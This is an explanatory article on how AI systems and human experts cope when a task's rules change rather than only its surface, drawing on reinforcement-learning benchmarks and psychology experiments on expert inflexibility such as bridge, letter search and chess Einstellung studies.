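# How AI systems cope when the structure of a task changes, and why familiar evaluations can miss it

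## Surface changes and structural changes

A task changes in structure when its rules, causes or goal change so that the old way of doing it becomes wrong or is no longer the best. It changes only on the surface when names, colours, wording or appearance differ but the correct way of doing it stays the same. The distinction matters to researchers in artificial intelligence because most test scores come from tasks whose rules stay fixed. A program may win almost every game of the kind it practised, or answer almost every question in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), but neither score directly measures how well it would do if one rule changed and everything looked the same. Psychologists have studied the same question in human experts for decades.

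A card game shows the difference between a surface change and a structural change. In many games, four players each put down one card, and the highest card of the suit wins the trick. If the cards are the 5, 9, jack and king of hearts, the king wins. If the pack is printed with stars instead of hearts, the king still wins, and a player who puts down the highest card to win tricks can keep doing so. If the hearts stay but the rule changes so that the lowest card wins, the 5 takes the trick. The cards look the same as they did at the start, but a player who still puts down the highest card to win is now choosing the worst of the four.

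The habit also fails if the highest card wins again but players lose a point for every trick they take. The king still wins the trick, so whoever plays it loses a point. This changes the goal of the game without changing what the move does.

### The parts of a task

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the standard way to describe a task is as a Markov decision process. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define this as a set of situations, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation), a reward function and a distribution over starting situations. They add an observation function when the program sees only part of the situation. A policy is a rule that gives the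 probability of choosing each action in each situation, and the best policy collects the most reward on average. In the card game, the situation is the cards on the table and in the players' hands, and the policy is "play high". The lowest-card rule changes the transition function, and the penalty changes the reward function.

With the task in this form, "only the names changed" has an exact meaning. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, define a relabelling as a pairing of every old situation $s$ with exactly one new situation $f(s)$, and of every action $a$ available there with exactly one new action $g_s(a)$, such that

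$$p(\tilde{s}, r \mid s, a) = p'(f(\tilde{s}), r \mid f(s), g_s(a)).$$

The chance of reaching the next situation $\tilde{s}$ with reward $r$ is the same in both tasks once the names are translated, so the best policies of the two tasks correspond one to one. An agent can play the new task well by translating the situation back into the old terms, looking up the old action and translating that action into the new terms.

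Some changes to the rewards are harmless too. In Joosten and Küfer's example, a newsvendor orders papers each day using an uncertain demand forecast and earns the day's profit. If she were instead paid that profit minus what she would have made by ordering exactly the forecast amount, her rewards would change. Her best order would stay the same, because the amount subtracted does not depend on what she orders.

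The relabelling result guarantees that a translation exists, but not that the player knows it. Under the lowest-card rule, for example, reading the ranks upside down (the 2 as an ace, the 3 as a king and so on) makes the new game a perfect relabelling of the old one. Somebody who had never seen a pack of cards would find the two games equally easy. The change is structural for the experienced player because the cards have kept their old names while the meanings of those names have changed. The test is therefore whether the old policy, applied to things as the player recognises them, is still the best one. In *NovelGym*, a test environment for agents (programs that act in a world rather than only answer questions), Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) make a related point about novelty in general. A flipped floor plan is new to an agent that assumes a particular layout, but may not be new to one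 that steers by distance sensors.

Surface changes can also do damage when the correct way of doing the task still works but the system fails to recognise it. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) gives success rates for several types of agent in five simulated houses before and after a change of surface materials. Average success fell in all five, from 0.96 to 0.87 in the mildest case and from 0.90 to 0.32 in the worst. Each house had only one change of materials, so the results don't show how much of the 0.32 was due to the new materials and how much to the house. The most robust type of agent had nearly the same success rate in three of the houses but dropped from 1.00 to 0.70 in another. "Surface" and "structural" therefore describe what changed in the task, not how badly the change affects a particular system.

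Papers use these terms differently. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), for instance, uses "structure changes" only for changes to the locations, identifiers and relationships of resources, and calls changes to the conditions for valid actions "rule changes". By the definitions above, a new name for a file is usually a surface change, and a new rule about who may delete it is a structural change.

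### Changed inputs and changed relations

Statisticians make a similar distinction using two probabilities. For an input X and its right answer Y, P(X) describes how often each input turns up, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input. If P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, the change is usually called covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. The images look different, but the correct label for a cat is the same. If P(Y|X) changes, the change is called concept shift.

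In the card game, let X be the four cards on the table and Y the card that wins. Printing stars on the cards produces new inputs but doesn't change how rank determines the winner. Under the lowest-card rule, the same cards come up as often as before, but the probability that the king wins, given a 5, 9, jack and king, falls from 1 to 0.

The second kind of shift can't be detected from the inputs alone when only P(Y|X) changes, because the inputs look the same as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that coping with concept shift requires a later phase of learning in which the model receives information about the new relation between X and Y, possibly from a batch of freshly labelled examples. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise warns that the old data may offer little insight into the new situation. It adds that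 such shifts are common in tabular data, where unrecorded variables help determine the answer, whereas changes in P(X) dominate in image recognition because people label pictures consistently.

In the extreme case, every answer in a yes-or-no task flips. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the two tasks in this case as "directly at odds with each other". For example, the rule for a two-card trick might change, without announcement, so that the card that would have won now loses. If people keep predicting the winner in the same way, someone who was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time, and someone who was right 55% of the time is now right 45% of the time, so their ranking reverses.

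The two vocabularies do not match exactly. In a game or a robot task, the player's actions determine what it sees next, so a new rule usually changes P(X) as well. For example, a robot whose key has stopped working will see the closed door more often.

Reinforcement learning research has studied surface changes more than structural ones. Of the 55 test environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 could vary the starting situation and 29 what the agent sees, but only 20 could vary the reward and 19 the consequences of actions. Only one environment varied consequences alone, and none varied the reward alone. Part of the reason is that rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable laws. Another part is a principle of test design. In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) hold that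 there should be one policy that is optimal across all the training and test tasks. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid penalising a program for something it could not have known. But it also excludes, by design, tasks where the best action in the same situation changes, such as a game in which a player must play high on Monday and low on Tuesday.

But if the player can see which rule is in force, "read the rule and obey it" is a single policy that works best on both days. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark for computer-using and robot-controlling agents. Each of its 160 tasks comes in three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules, which the agent receives as text or video. An agent that acts the same way every time can succeed in at most one version. When the experimenters withheld the rule, no model succeeded more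 than 8% of the time.

### Measuring what happens after a change

The simplest measurements are a system's scores before and after the change, and the drop is the first score minus the second. The test is zero-shot if the system gets no practice on the changed task before the second measurement. A crossover occurs when more skilled systems do better than less skilled ones before the change but worse than them after it. The drop and the crossover are easy to confuse, and a few invented numbers show how much they can differ.

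| Player | Score before | Score after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Expert B | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Novice | 55 | 50 | 5 |

Expert A loses six times as many points as the novice but is still 10 points ahead, and is therefore the best choice for the changed game. Only expert B now scores below the novice. The literature on human experts shows why a larger drop should be distinguished from a lower final score. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, cites experiments with altered bridge rules as evidence that the more expert players were, the harder they found it to adapt. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, point out that the experts in those experiments still outperformed the novices, which is compatible with Kilov's claim.

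Even the comparison of drops depends on the scale. Suppose the scores are percentages on a yes-or-no task, where blind guessing earns 50. The novice was 5 points above guessing before the change and lost all 5. Expert A was 40 points above and lost 30. The expert lost more points, but the novice lost a larger share of its score above guessing. A player who starts near the guessing level cannot drop far, and one who guesses at random will show no drop at all. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection to ranking programs by the gap between their training and test scores.

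The test may also be easier or harder than the training, so a drop in score does not by itself prove inflexibility. If people who learned the changed game from scratch, with as much practice as expert A had in the old one, would reach only 70, then 20 of the expert's 30 lost points reflect a harder game. Old habits do not explain all of the other 10 either, because the expert has not yet had a chance to learn the new rule. The part of a loss that old habits cause is called interference, and separating it out requires controls for difficulty. Kim and Kim (2026) make the same allowance in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, an analysis of how to test reasoning, noting that a harder variant may lower a system's score even though the system is reusing the right idea.

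Some changes make the comparison easier than others. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts rule changes in small grid worlds by how they affect the length of the shortest solution. The solution gets longer if a door now needs two keys, and shorter if the door no longer needs a key. If a door that opened with the yellow key now opens only with the blue one, the shortest solution stays about the same length, so the new version should be no harder for a newcomer.

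Immediately after a change of key, an agent with 500,000 steps of training scored about 0.05, where an agent acting at random scores zero. After one full attempt it reached 0.22. It needed roughly 300,000 further steps to level off at about 0.8, which was below its score before the change. This record of performance against experience since the change is called an adaptation curve, and it shows much more than the initial drop does. The final shortfall is the most interesting part, because the new task appeared no harder than the old one. Interference is a plausible explanation, though one agent's curve is weak evidence for it.

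Results from NovelGym, where an agent has to gather materials and craft a pogo stick, show how much the recovery curve adds to the initial drop in performance. Goel and colleagues took a learning agent that succeeded every time after 4 million steps of training, and changed the rules. In one version, trees broke only when the agent used an axe. In another, a fence surrounded every log, and the agent had to break the fence first. Both changes took its success rate from 1 to 0, so the drop alone doesn't distinguish them. But the agent needed about 114,000 steps to recover from the first change and 702,000 to recover from the second. Recovering from the axe rule took less than 3% as many steps as the original training, so the agent may have kept most of its old skill even though its success rate fell to 0.

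The opposite mistake is to treat an unchanged score as evidence of flexibility. Goel and colleagues also placed a chest in the world that held every ingredient the agent needed. The old routine still worked, so success rates hardly changed. One type of agent combined a planner with a learning component that started only when an action failed. No action failed, so the agent never adapted and kept gathering its materials one by one. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on. An agent has to experience this change to learn of it, so one that has learned to avoid the lava never finds out. In cases like these, the old method still works but is no longer the best, and only a comparison with the best achievable score will reveal the loss.

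### What kind of system is taking the test

A specialised system is an AI system trained or tuned for one task or a narrow family of tasks. These systems work in quite different ways, and how a system works determines how a rule change can affect it.

A fixed policy is the simplest case, because training determines which action it takes in each situation and it doesn't change afterwards. If the rules change so that the lowest card wins, it will still play the king, because it has no input for the rule change. A system that searches or reasons at test time works out its move when the situation comes up. If it receives the new rule in a form it can use, it can calculate that the 5 wins the trick without any change to what it learned in training. A system that retrains adjusts its parameters using experience with the changed task. It may lose a few thousand tricks before it starts to play low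 cards, and the retrained system is, strictly, a different system from the one first tested.

The boundaries are blurry. A network with fixed parameters may still store information about what has happened so far in a game and use it to change its behaviour partway through. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot performance if the adjustment happens within a single attempt.

A system that searches at test time can succeed by making enough attempts, whether or not it has understood the rules of the task. Kim and Kim describe two systems that both fail at first and later give the same correct answer. One uses the reason for the failure to correct the faulty part of its proposal, while the other produces new, unrelated proposals until one passes. They get the same final score, but only the first has shown that it revises a belief when evidence contradicts it. Kim and Kim therefore want evaluators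 to fix the budget of attempts and computation and report it next to the score.

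## Experiments in which human experts faced changed rules

The best-known experiment on experts and changed rules used the card game bridge. In bridge, two pairs of partners bid for the right to name the trump suit, committing themselves to winning a certain number of tricks, and then play out the cards. In 1989 the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg modified the game and had experts and novices play it against a computer. Some of the changes were perceptual, and others altered the game's deep structure. According to a summary by Bilalić and colleagues, the experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to the deep changes, while the perceptual changes impaired the novices more.

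The experts' knowledge of the old rules probably contributed to their larger drop after a deep change. The drop alone doesn't show this, because experts start with higher scores than novices and so have more points to lose. But if starting level were the whole explanation, the experts should also have lost more when only the game's appearance changed, and the summary suggests that the novices lost more in that case.

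The experts in the bridge study still finished ahead of the novices, so this was not a crossover, but that part of the result tends to be overlooked. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) lists the study among those in which novices can outperform experts, although its description says only that the experts had a harder time adapting. Wiley also says the change was to the bidding procedure. If only the bidding changed, the experts' skill at playing out the cards would have kept its value, which would help to explain why they stayed ahead. Bilalić and colleagues do not specify which rules changed. Neither account gives the number of players, their scores or the time they took to recover, so they support a claim about the direction of the effect but not about its size or duration.

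Readers can also easily mistake citations of this bridge research for several independent findings. Sternberg and Frensch's 1992 chapter, *On Being an Expert*, lists it as an unpublished manuscript from 1989. They also wrote "Skill-related differences in game playing" for Sternberg's *Complex problem solving* (1991), which Bilalić and colleagues cite for the experts' continued lead. Kilov cites the 1992 chapter for the experts' difficulty in adapting. Both chapters draw on the same research, so a reader who follows only one of these citations learns either that the experts kept their lead or that they had difficulty adapting, but not both.

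Bilalić and colleagues also object that changing the rules of a game creates a new game. Bridge experts are not experts in modified bridge, so their difficulties with it do not show that experts are inflexible in their area of expertise.

They are right about the word "expert", but this does not answer the question about changed rules. That question is how a skill fares after a structural change, such as this move from an old game to a closely related new one.

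### Swapping targets and distractors

The bridge summaries don't show whether the modified game was simply harder. Ruling that out requires a changed task that would be no harder than the old one for a newcomer, and a record of how people performed before any practice. The experiments in Shiffrin and Schneider's *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (1977) met both requirements.

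Four people with no experience of the task looked for letters in a rapid sequence of displays. At the start of each trial they saw four consonants to look for (the targets). Twenty displays followed, each containing two letters and lasting 200 milliseconds, and they responded if they spotted a target. The targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the letters to ignore (the distractors) from the other. Two people began with targets from B to L and distractors from Q to Z, and the other two began with the reverse.

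In the first trials, the participants detected just over 50% of the targets. After 1,500 trials they detected about 90%, and their false alarms had dropped from about 12% to about 3%. After another 600 trials with faster displays, the experimenters swapped the two sets of letters, told everyone about the swap and returned to the original speed. Each pair now had the task the other pair had started with, so the new task was no harder in itself.

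After the swap, detection fell well below the level at which the same people had started. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 to reach it the first time. This is a true crossover, though the participants were compared with their own earlier performance and not with a separate group of novices. The gap may even understate the interference, because the participants had already done seven sessions with the same displays and the same way of responding, which should have given them an advantage over their first day.

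Bilalić and colleagues remark that people can often spot and correct this kind of carry-over, because their performance suffers. In this experiment, people knew about the swap from the start and heard a tone after every error, but they still needed more than twice as much practice as before. Before the swap, they had stopped rehearsing the four letters and only glanced at them. Afterwards, they tried various approaches and ended up rehearsing again.

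Shiffrin and Schneider ran another swap with people who had done roughly 20,000 trials in earlier experiments. (A footnote gives three participants, but the method description implies four.) Those who had always looked for consonants among digits now had to look for digits among consonants, and the others made the opposite switch. All the participants predicted that the swap would make no difference. Before the swap, when two targets appeared in displays lasting 60 milliseconds, they detected both about 80% of the time. Afterwards they detected both only about 20% of the time, and this barely improved over 12 blocks of 132 trials.

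The 60-point drop is large, but it does not establish a crossover, because there is no score for beginners at that speed. They might also have detected both targets 20% of the time or less.

A second task in the same experiment helps to explain the drop. Its targets and distractors came from the same category and changed roles from trial to trial, so a 7 might be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. Performance hardly changed when the experimenters replaced the digits with consonants, or the consonants with digits. People who had spent thousands of trials looking for consonants among digits did very badly when they had to look for digits among consonants, but had no unusual trouble looking for consonants among other consonants. General tiredness or a dislike of new material would not produce that difference.

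Shiffrin and Schneider explained this by proposing that the old targets still drew attention. Distractors that draw attention pull it away from the new targets, but if the targets also draw attention, the effects cancel out on average. In a further experiment that supported this explanation, a single old target in a part of the display that people were supposed to ignore greatly reduced their detection of a real target elsewhere.

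Some of what these people knew was still useful. When the experimenters slowed the displays to 120 milliseconds, people did better on the swapped task than they had at 200 milliseconds on the task in which targets and distractors came from the same category. They seem to have stopped comparing each character with the particular digits on their list and started looking for any digit, a deliberate search that relied on a distinction they had known since childhood. But Shiffrin and Schneider found that even after 30 blocks, people had not appreciably regained their earlier fast, effortless detection.

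### Practice with roles that keep changing

People can also become good at a task in which the roles change constantly. In another of Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, four new participants learned two fixed groups of four consonants. On each trial the experimenters chose at random which group would supply the targets and which the distractors, so a letter to find on one trial could be a letter to ignore on the next. The list at the start of each trial made the roles clear.

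The participants did this for 24 sessions of about an hour, alternating with a version in which all the letters mixed freely. They improved at both and then levelled off. With the fixed groups, looking for four letters eventually became as easy as looking for two, which suggests that the participants had learned each group as a category and were searching for that category. With freely mixed letters, four remained harder than two, and performance was worse overall.

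Long practice therefore does not have to tie a person to one assignment of roles. These people got better at deliberate search, and they developed automatic detection only later, when the experimenters fixed the roles. The large losses after the earlier swaps followed practice in which the same characters had always been targets. This makes the consistency of practice a more likely cause of the losses than the amount, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

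All of this evidence comes from a handful of people doing a very fast visual task. The small samples make it harder to estimate how much people differ than to show that the effect exists, since the losses were large and each person did thousands of trials. The speed of the task is a more serious limit. Someone who has 200 milliseconds to look at two letters has little chance to overrule a habit, whereas a bridge player can stop and think about which card to play. The swap is therefore good evidence that practice can leave people worse off than beginners, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens to experts who have time to reason.

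### Accountants and tax cases

Tax work is closer to that kind of expertise. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on introductory tax courses with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Participants read a decided case and then worked on a tax problem. The case was analogous to the problem only some of the time, so the experimenters could see how much people carried over from a relevant case.

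In the first experiment, people applied only a limited amount of what they had learned from a case to a later problem, and experience made no difference. In the next two, the experimenters tried to increase this transfer by getting people to process the case in a way that suited the later problem and by giving them several cases instead of one. This help increased transfer among the students but unexpectedly reduced it among the practitioners. When the experimenters went back to the practitioners' answers, they traced the reduction to the more experienced ones, who had a rule they applied routinely, which interfered when the extra help brought it to mind. The less experienced practitioners behaved as predicted.

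Later descriptions make this sound more like a straightforward change in the law. In Wiley's account, expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply what they had just read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. Kilov describes a new tax law that superseded an old one. But a decided case may only establish an exception to a rule that accountants use every day, leaving that rule right for most clients. A practitioner who then relies on the rule too much has missed an exception, which is a different mistake from following a law that no longer exists.

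Wiley describes the accounting experts as doing worse than the novices, which would be a crossover. The opposite effects of the extra help do not by themselves imply one, since the practitioners' lead over the students could have shrunk without disappearing. The experiments also did not test the same people before and after a change in the law, so they do not measure a drop in performance as the letter-search experiments do.

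The most useful finding may be that experts and novices did not differ in the first experiment. The practitioners were just as experienced there, yet their experience did not put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage appeared when something in the task prompted them to recall the routine rule. That fits the letter searches, where the old habit hurt performance when old targets were on the screen as distractors. The explanation is still tentative for the accountants, because the experimenters proposed it after seeing results they had not predicted.

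### When a skill stops being useful

Experts can lose their advantage without any interference. Chess players remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov and Wiley both cite this result, from a 1973 study by William Chase and Herbert Simon, and Wiley adds that the experts did slightly worse than the novices on random boards. Random boards lack the patterns that make the experts' knowledge useful. If that were the only effect, experts would be expected to fall to about the novices' level and no further.

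As a rough guide to the other results, performance well below a beginner's, as in the letter searches, needs some further explanation, and interference is the obvious one. But an expert who stays above the novices may be suffering from interference too. If most of a player's card sense still applied in modified bridge, an expert could lose a good deal to old habits and still stay well ahead of novices. The lack of a crossover in bridge therefore doesn't show that the old habits were harmless.

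One example from outside the laboratory comes from competitive chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov organised the first tournament in which each human player worked with a computer. Kilov reports that Kasparov had beaten one opponent 4–0 in traditional play a month earlier, but only drew 3–3 with the same opponent in the new format. The pieces moved as before, but players no longer had to calculate tactics unaided, so the best way to play had changed. Kasparov thought the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

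Unlike most stories about rule changes in sport, this one includes a score from before the change. But the evidence is still only ten games between two people. A player who wins three games out of four will win four in a row nearly a third of the time, so the 4–0 result may have exaggerated Kasparov's original lead. The match after the change was a draw, so his opponent did not overtake him. The computer gave his opponent much of what Kasparov already had, which could explain the draw even if Kasparov's habits did not hold him back.

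Writers on the drawbacks of expertise also cite a 1995 study by Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt, in which waitresses and bartenders judged the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container less accurately than people with less serving experience. Their experience may well have led them to picture the problem in an unhelpful way. But the rules of their work had not changed, and as Bilalić and colleagues point out, being an expert at serving drinks does not make someone an expert at this task.

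## Why expertise sometimes reduces flexibility

Practice makes people faster partly because they can remember what to do instead of working it out. This helps as long as the old answers stay right. Most explanations of why experts struggle when a task changes start from this idea.

### How practice can get in the way

One explanation is that experts remember answers instead of working them out. Bilalić and colleagues summarise the psychologist Gordon Logan's version of this idea, called instance theory. A beginner solves a problem with a slow general method, and each attempt leaves a memory of the problem and its answer. When a similar problem comes up, the person recalls stored answers while also applying the general method, and uses whichever answer comes first. Each repetition adds another stored answer, which makes it more likely that a remembered answer will come first. If the rules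 then change, the old answer still comes first, and the person has to notice that it is wrong and hold it back long enough for the slow method to produce a new one.

Experts also learn where to look. Chess players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks, and link them to moves that have worked before. Brams, Ziv and colleagues (2019) describe the related information-reduction hypothesis, that experts process less information by attending selectively to what matters for the task. In a card game where suits have never mattered, an expert will have stopped looking at them. If a new rule then makes hearts worth double, the expert may miss a difference that a beginner would see.

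A person can also misjudge what kind of problem they face, which rules out some options before any search begins. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000), in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, describe how experienced bush-fire commanders predicted the spread of a fire when a light wind was blowing downhill. Fire tends to spread with the wind and uphill, so the two influences conflicted. The commanders expected the fire to follow the wind if they thought the task was to bring it under control, but to go uphill if they thought it was a back burn, which firefighters light to starve a larger fire of fuel. The physics is the same in both cases, but back burns really are more likely to go uphill, so this rule of thumb is right often enough that the commanders had little reason to drop it.

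Lewandowsky and colleagues turned this into a learning experiment. The type of fire gave fairly accurate predictions, while wind and slope together could give perfect ones. People who saw a diagram about wind and slope at the start learned to use both. Those who saw it only after learning to rely on the type of fire kept relying on it. The proposed explanation is that once one clue predicts the outcome well, people make too few errors to learn much about the others. These participants had practised only within the experiment, so an early habit can block a better one even without years of experience.

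The finding that waitresses and bartenders misjudge water levels, once a popular example of a misleading way of seeing a problem, now looks doubtful. Bilalić and colleagues note that a more controlled replication in 1997 found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better, not worse.

### Dane's account of entrenchment

The management scholar Erik Dane (2010) named the general problem cognitive entrenchment in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*. He defines it as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas, meaning their organised knowledge of a field and how its parts fit together. This stability becomes a fault when the facts change and the schema doesn't, but it is not a fault in itself, since a doctor whose understanding of the heart changed every week would be dangerous. Long training can also make a neural network worse at learning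 new things, but for different reasons.

Dane argues that experts can avoid entrenchment, because it depends on their surroundings and attention as well as their expertise. Experts who regularly face new situations in their field have to keep revising what they know. Experts who give some of their attention to tasks outside their field should also be less entrenched.

The evidence for these theoretical predictions is uneven. The letter-search experiments, in which people also improved when the roles kept changing, give some support to the prediction about surroundings. There is much less evidence for the prediction about outside interests.

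### A familiar solution and a better one

The Einstellung effect is the tendency of a familiar solution to block a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. With jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3 litres, for example, you can get 20 litres by filling the largest jug, then pouring off 23 litres once and 3 litres twice. It is much easier to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3. After five practice puzzles that called for the long method, over 80% of participants missed the short one on puzzles like this. Luchins then gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice puzzles.

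Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in chess players, whose habits came from years of play. In their first problem, White could win in five moves by "smothered mate", a famous sequence that players learn early, or in three moves by a less familiar route. The experimenters asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw an almost identical position, with one black bishop moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second position.

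| Players | Average rating | Found the three-move win with smothered mate available | Found it with smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0% |

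All the experts who missed the three-move win found it once the smothered mate was gone, so they did not lack the necessary knowledge. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues compared experts who had the smothered mate available with weaker players who didn't. Masters did about as well as Class B players, and international masters about as well as Class A players. Those gaps are about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. A player rated 600 points below an opponent normally has almost no chance of winning. Candidate masters and Class C players both scored zero, so comparing them adds little. In a second experiment with four more ordinary positions, the distraction again reduced experts' performance by the equivalent of about 600 points.

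The six grandmasters also noticed the smothered mate first, but all of them went on to find the shorter win, typically within seven seconds. Six people is a small group, and the curve the experimenters fitted to all the experts' results gives an average grandmaster only a 64% chance of success. Still, the familiar solution clearly interfered less the stronger the player was. Bilalić and colleagues also tried the original position on some players below candidate master, and all of them failed. Experts therefore did worse than weaker players only when the weaker players had an easier version of the problem.

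After finding the first answer, the players who failed searched for a shorter win for eight or nine seconds, about as long as the successful players needed. Twelve other experts underestimated the effect. After looking at both solutions, they predicted on average that 74% of masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% did.

Stronger players may have already known some of the better moves, but they were also better at getting past the familiar move once they had seen it. In the second experiment, international masters and grandmasters spotted the better move immediately about half the time. When they didn't see it immediately, they still found it on 11 of 12 occasions, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

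The third experiment comes closest to a changed rule. It involved 12 specialists in one opening, who all knew a standard plan and that it fails if a certain bishop stands on a different square. In the last position the bishop was on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players considered the plan and rejected it. They had learned an exception to a rule and applied it where it no longer held.

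The rules of chess stayed the same throughout these experiments. A grandmaster who can find an alternative to a smothered mate might still have trouble if the rules changed so that bishops moved like knights.

### What the players were looking at

An earlier eye-tracking study by Bilalić and the same co-authors found that experts kept looking at the squares in the familiar solution even while they reported searching for alternatives. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, followed up with 17 experts and 17 novices; the novices were unrated but active club players. One problem contained a familiar-looking attack that was good but not the best move. Eight experts and eight novices chose it, and they kept looking at that part of the board until the end. The other nine experts found a better move elsewhere and gradually looked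 away from the attack.

In three other problems the familiar-looking attack was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually turned their attention elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players who recognize a blunder realize they need to keep looking, while players who find a good move have no such warning. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing one problem with three, and the problem with the good move always came first. Players may have become more suspicious over time, although the experimenters mixed in eight unrelated problems to disguise the purpose.

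### Baseball knowledge and word puzzles

The chess experiments showed no crossover, but an experiment with word puzzles did. Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, showed 24 students three words at a time and asked for a fourth that makes a phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some puzzles were designed to mislead people who knew about baseball. "Plate", "broken" and "shot" suggest "home" to a baseball fan, because of home plate, but "home" doesn't go with "shot". The answer is "glass".

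Students who knew more about baseball solved 15% of the misleading puzzles, while the others solved 40%. Both groups solved half of the ordinary puzzles, so a general difference in ability does not explain the gap. In a second experiment with new participants, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, 27% against 46%.

These people were experts only in a loose sense. They had answered at least 15 of 45 questions about baseball correctly, and the best score in the first experiment was 32. Ormerod, Fritz and Ridgway (1999), in *From deep to superficial categorization with increasing expertise*, object more broadly that tests like this undermine experts' skills by design, so they may show only that "experts make poor novices". This is a good reason not to conclude that experts are inflexible at their own work, but the puzzles still show that knowledge can come to mind when it is useless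 and make a simple answer harder to find.

In the second experiment, Wiley also tested whether a break helped people get past the wrong idea. Everyone attempted the puzzles twice, with the second attempt coming either immediately or after ten minutes of unrelated tasks. The break helped people who knew little about baseball, but those who knew more improved more if they tried again immediately. Wiley argues that seeing the words again reactivates an expert's knowledge, so waiting for the wrong idea to fade doesn't work. Ten minutes is hardly a fair test of Dane's suggestion about attention outside one's field, but the result counts against the simplest version, in which a change of activity is enough.

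*When two heads are better than one expert* (Wiley and Jolly, 2003) reports that warnings did not help either, but working with a partner seemed to. Pairs with one knowledgeable and one less knowledgeable member solved about eight of the ten misleading puzzles, compared with about six for the other pairs. One possible reason is that saying a wrong answer aloud made it easier to recognise as wrong. However, there were only seven pairs of each kind, and the difference between the mixed pairs and the pairs of two knowledgeable people could be due to chance.

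### Memory for random chess positions

Chess experts lost most of their memory advantage on Chase and Simon's random boards. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon reviewed later experiments and found that strong players still generally remembered somewhat more than weak ones on random boards, although the difference was much smaller than for positions from real games. A likely reason is that a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. Random boards are therefore a poor example of entrenchment, and they don't show that expertise is worthless outside familiar patterns, as is often assumed.

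Bilalić and colleagues cite experiments in which reflecting the chessboard, or shifting parts of it, affected players' recall. Swapping left and right is almost purely a surface change, because every piece still attacks and defends the same pieces as before. Its effect on recall suggests that players store the exact squares as well as the relations between pieces.

### Experts who adapt

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are precise and efficient as long as conditions stay stable, from adaptive experts, who can apply what they know in new situations. The Innovation Show's *The Curse of Expertise* attributes the flexibility of adaptive experts to variation, struggle and even failure. The distinction is useful but can easily become circular, because calling people adaptive after they have adapted doesn't explain why they did. Predicting who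 will adapt requires a measure taken beforehand, such as how varied their experience has been.

In 2002, Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski compared two groups that differed in this way, restaurant managers and business consultants. They gave both groups unfamiliar problems about running restaurants, and the consultants did better, even though the managers had far more experience of restaurants. They suggested that the variety of the consultants' work had given them a better theoretical understanding of business. The result fits the idea that varied experience protects against entrenchment but doesn't prove it, because people choose their careers, and consultants may also differ from managers in education or in how often they solve hypothetical business cases.

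Ormerod and colleagues also found more flexibility among specialists. They asked designers of mathematics exam questions and experienced mathematics teachers to sort 12 questions into groups in as many ways as they could. The designers, who also had teaching experience, found 4.2 ways on average and the teachers 3.5. All but one of the teachers began by sorting the questions by mathematical topic, while many designers began with something else, such as difficulty. The difference is small and the task has no right answer, but the result goes against the idea that specialising leaves people with fewer ways of seeing a problem.

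People can replace even a method that they have practised for years. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a man who trained in mental multiplication for 500 sessions using one strategy, then became considerably faster almost as soon as an experimenter taught him a more efficient one. Having the new method explained to him probably helped, whereas the fire-prediction learners saw only a diagram and had to work out for themselves that their old rule was second best.

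### Is expertise a store of narrow patterns?

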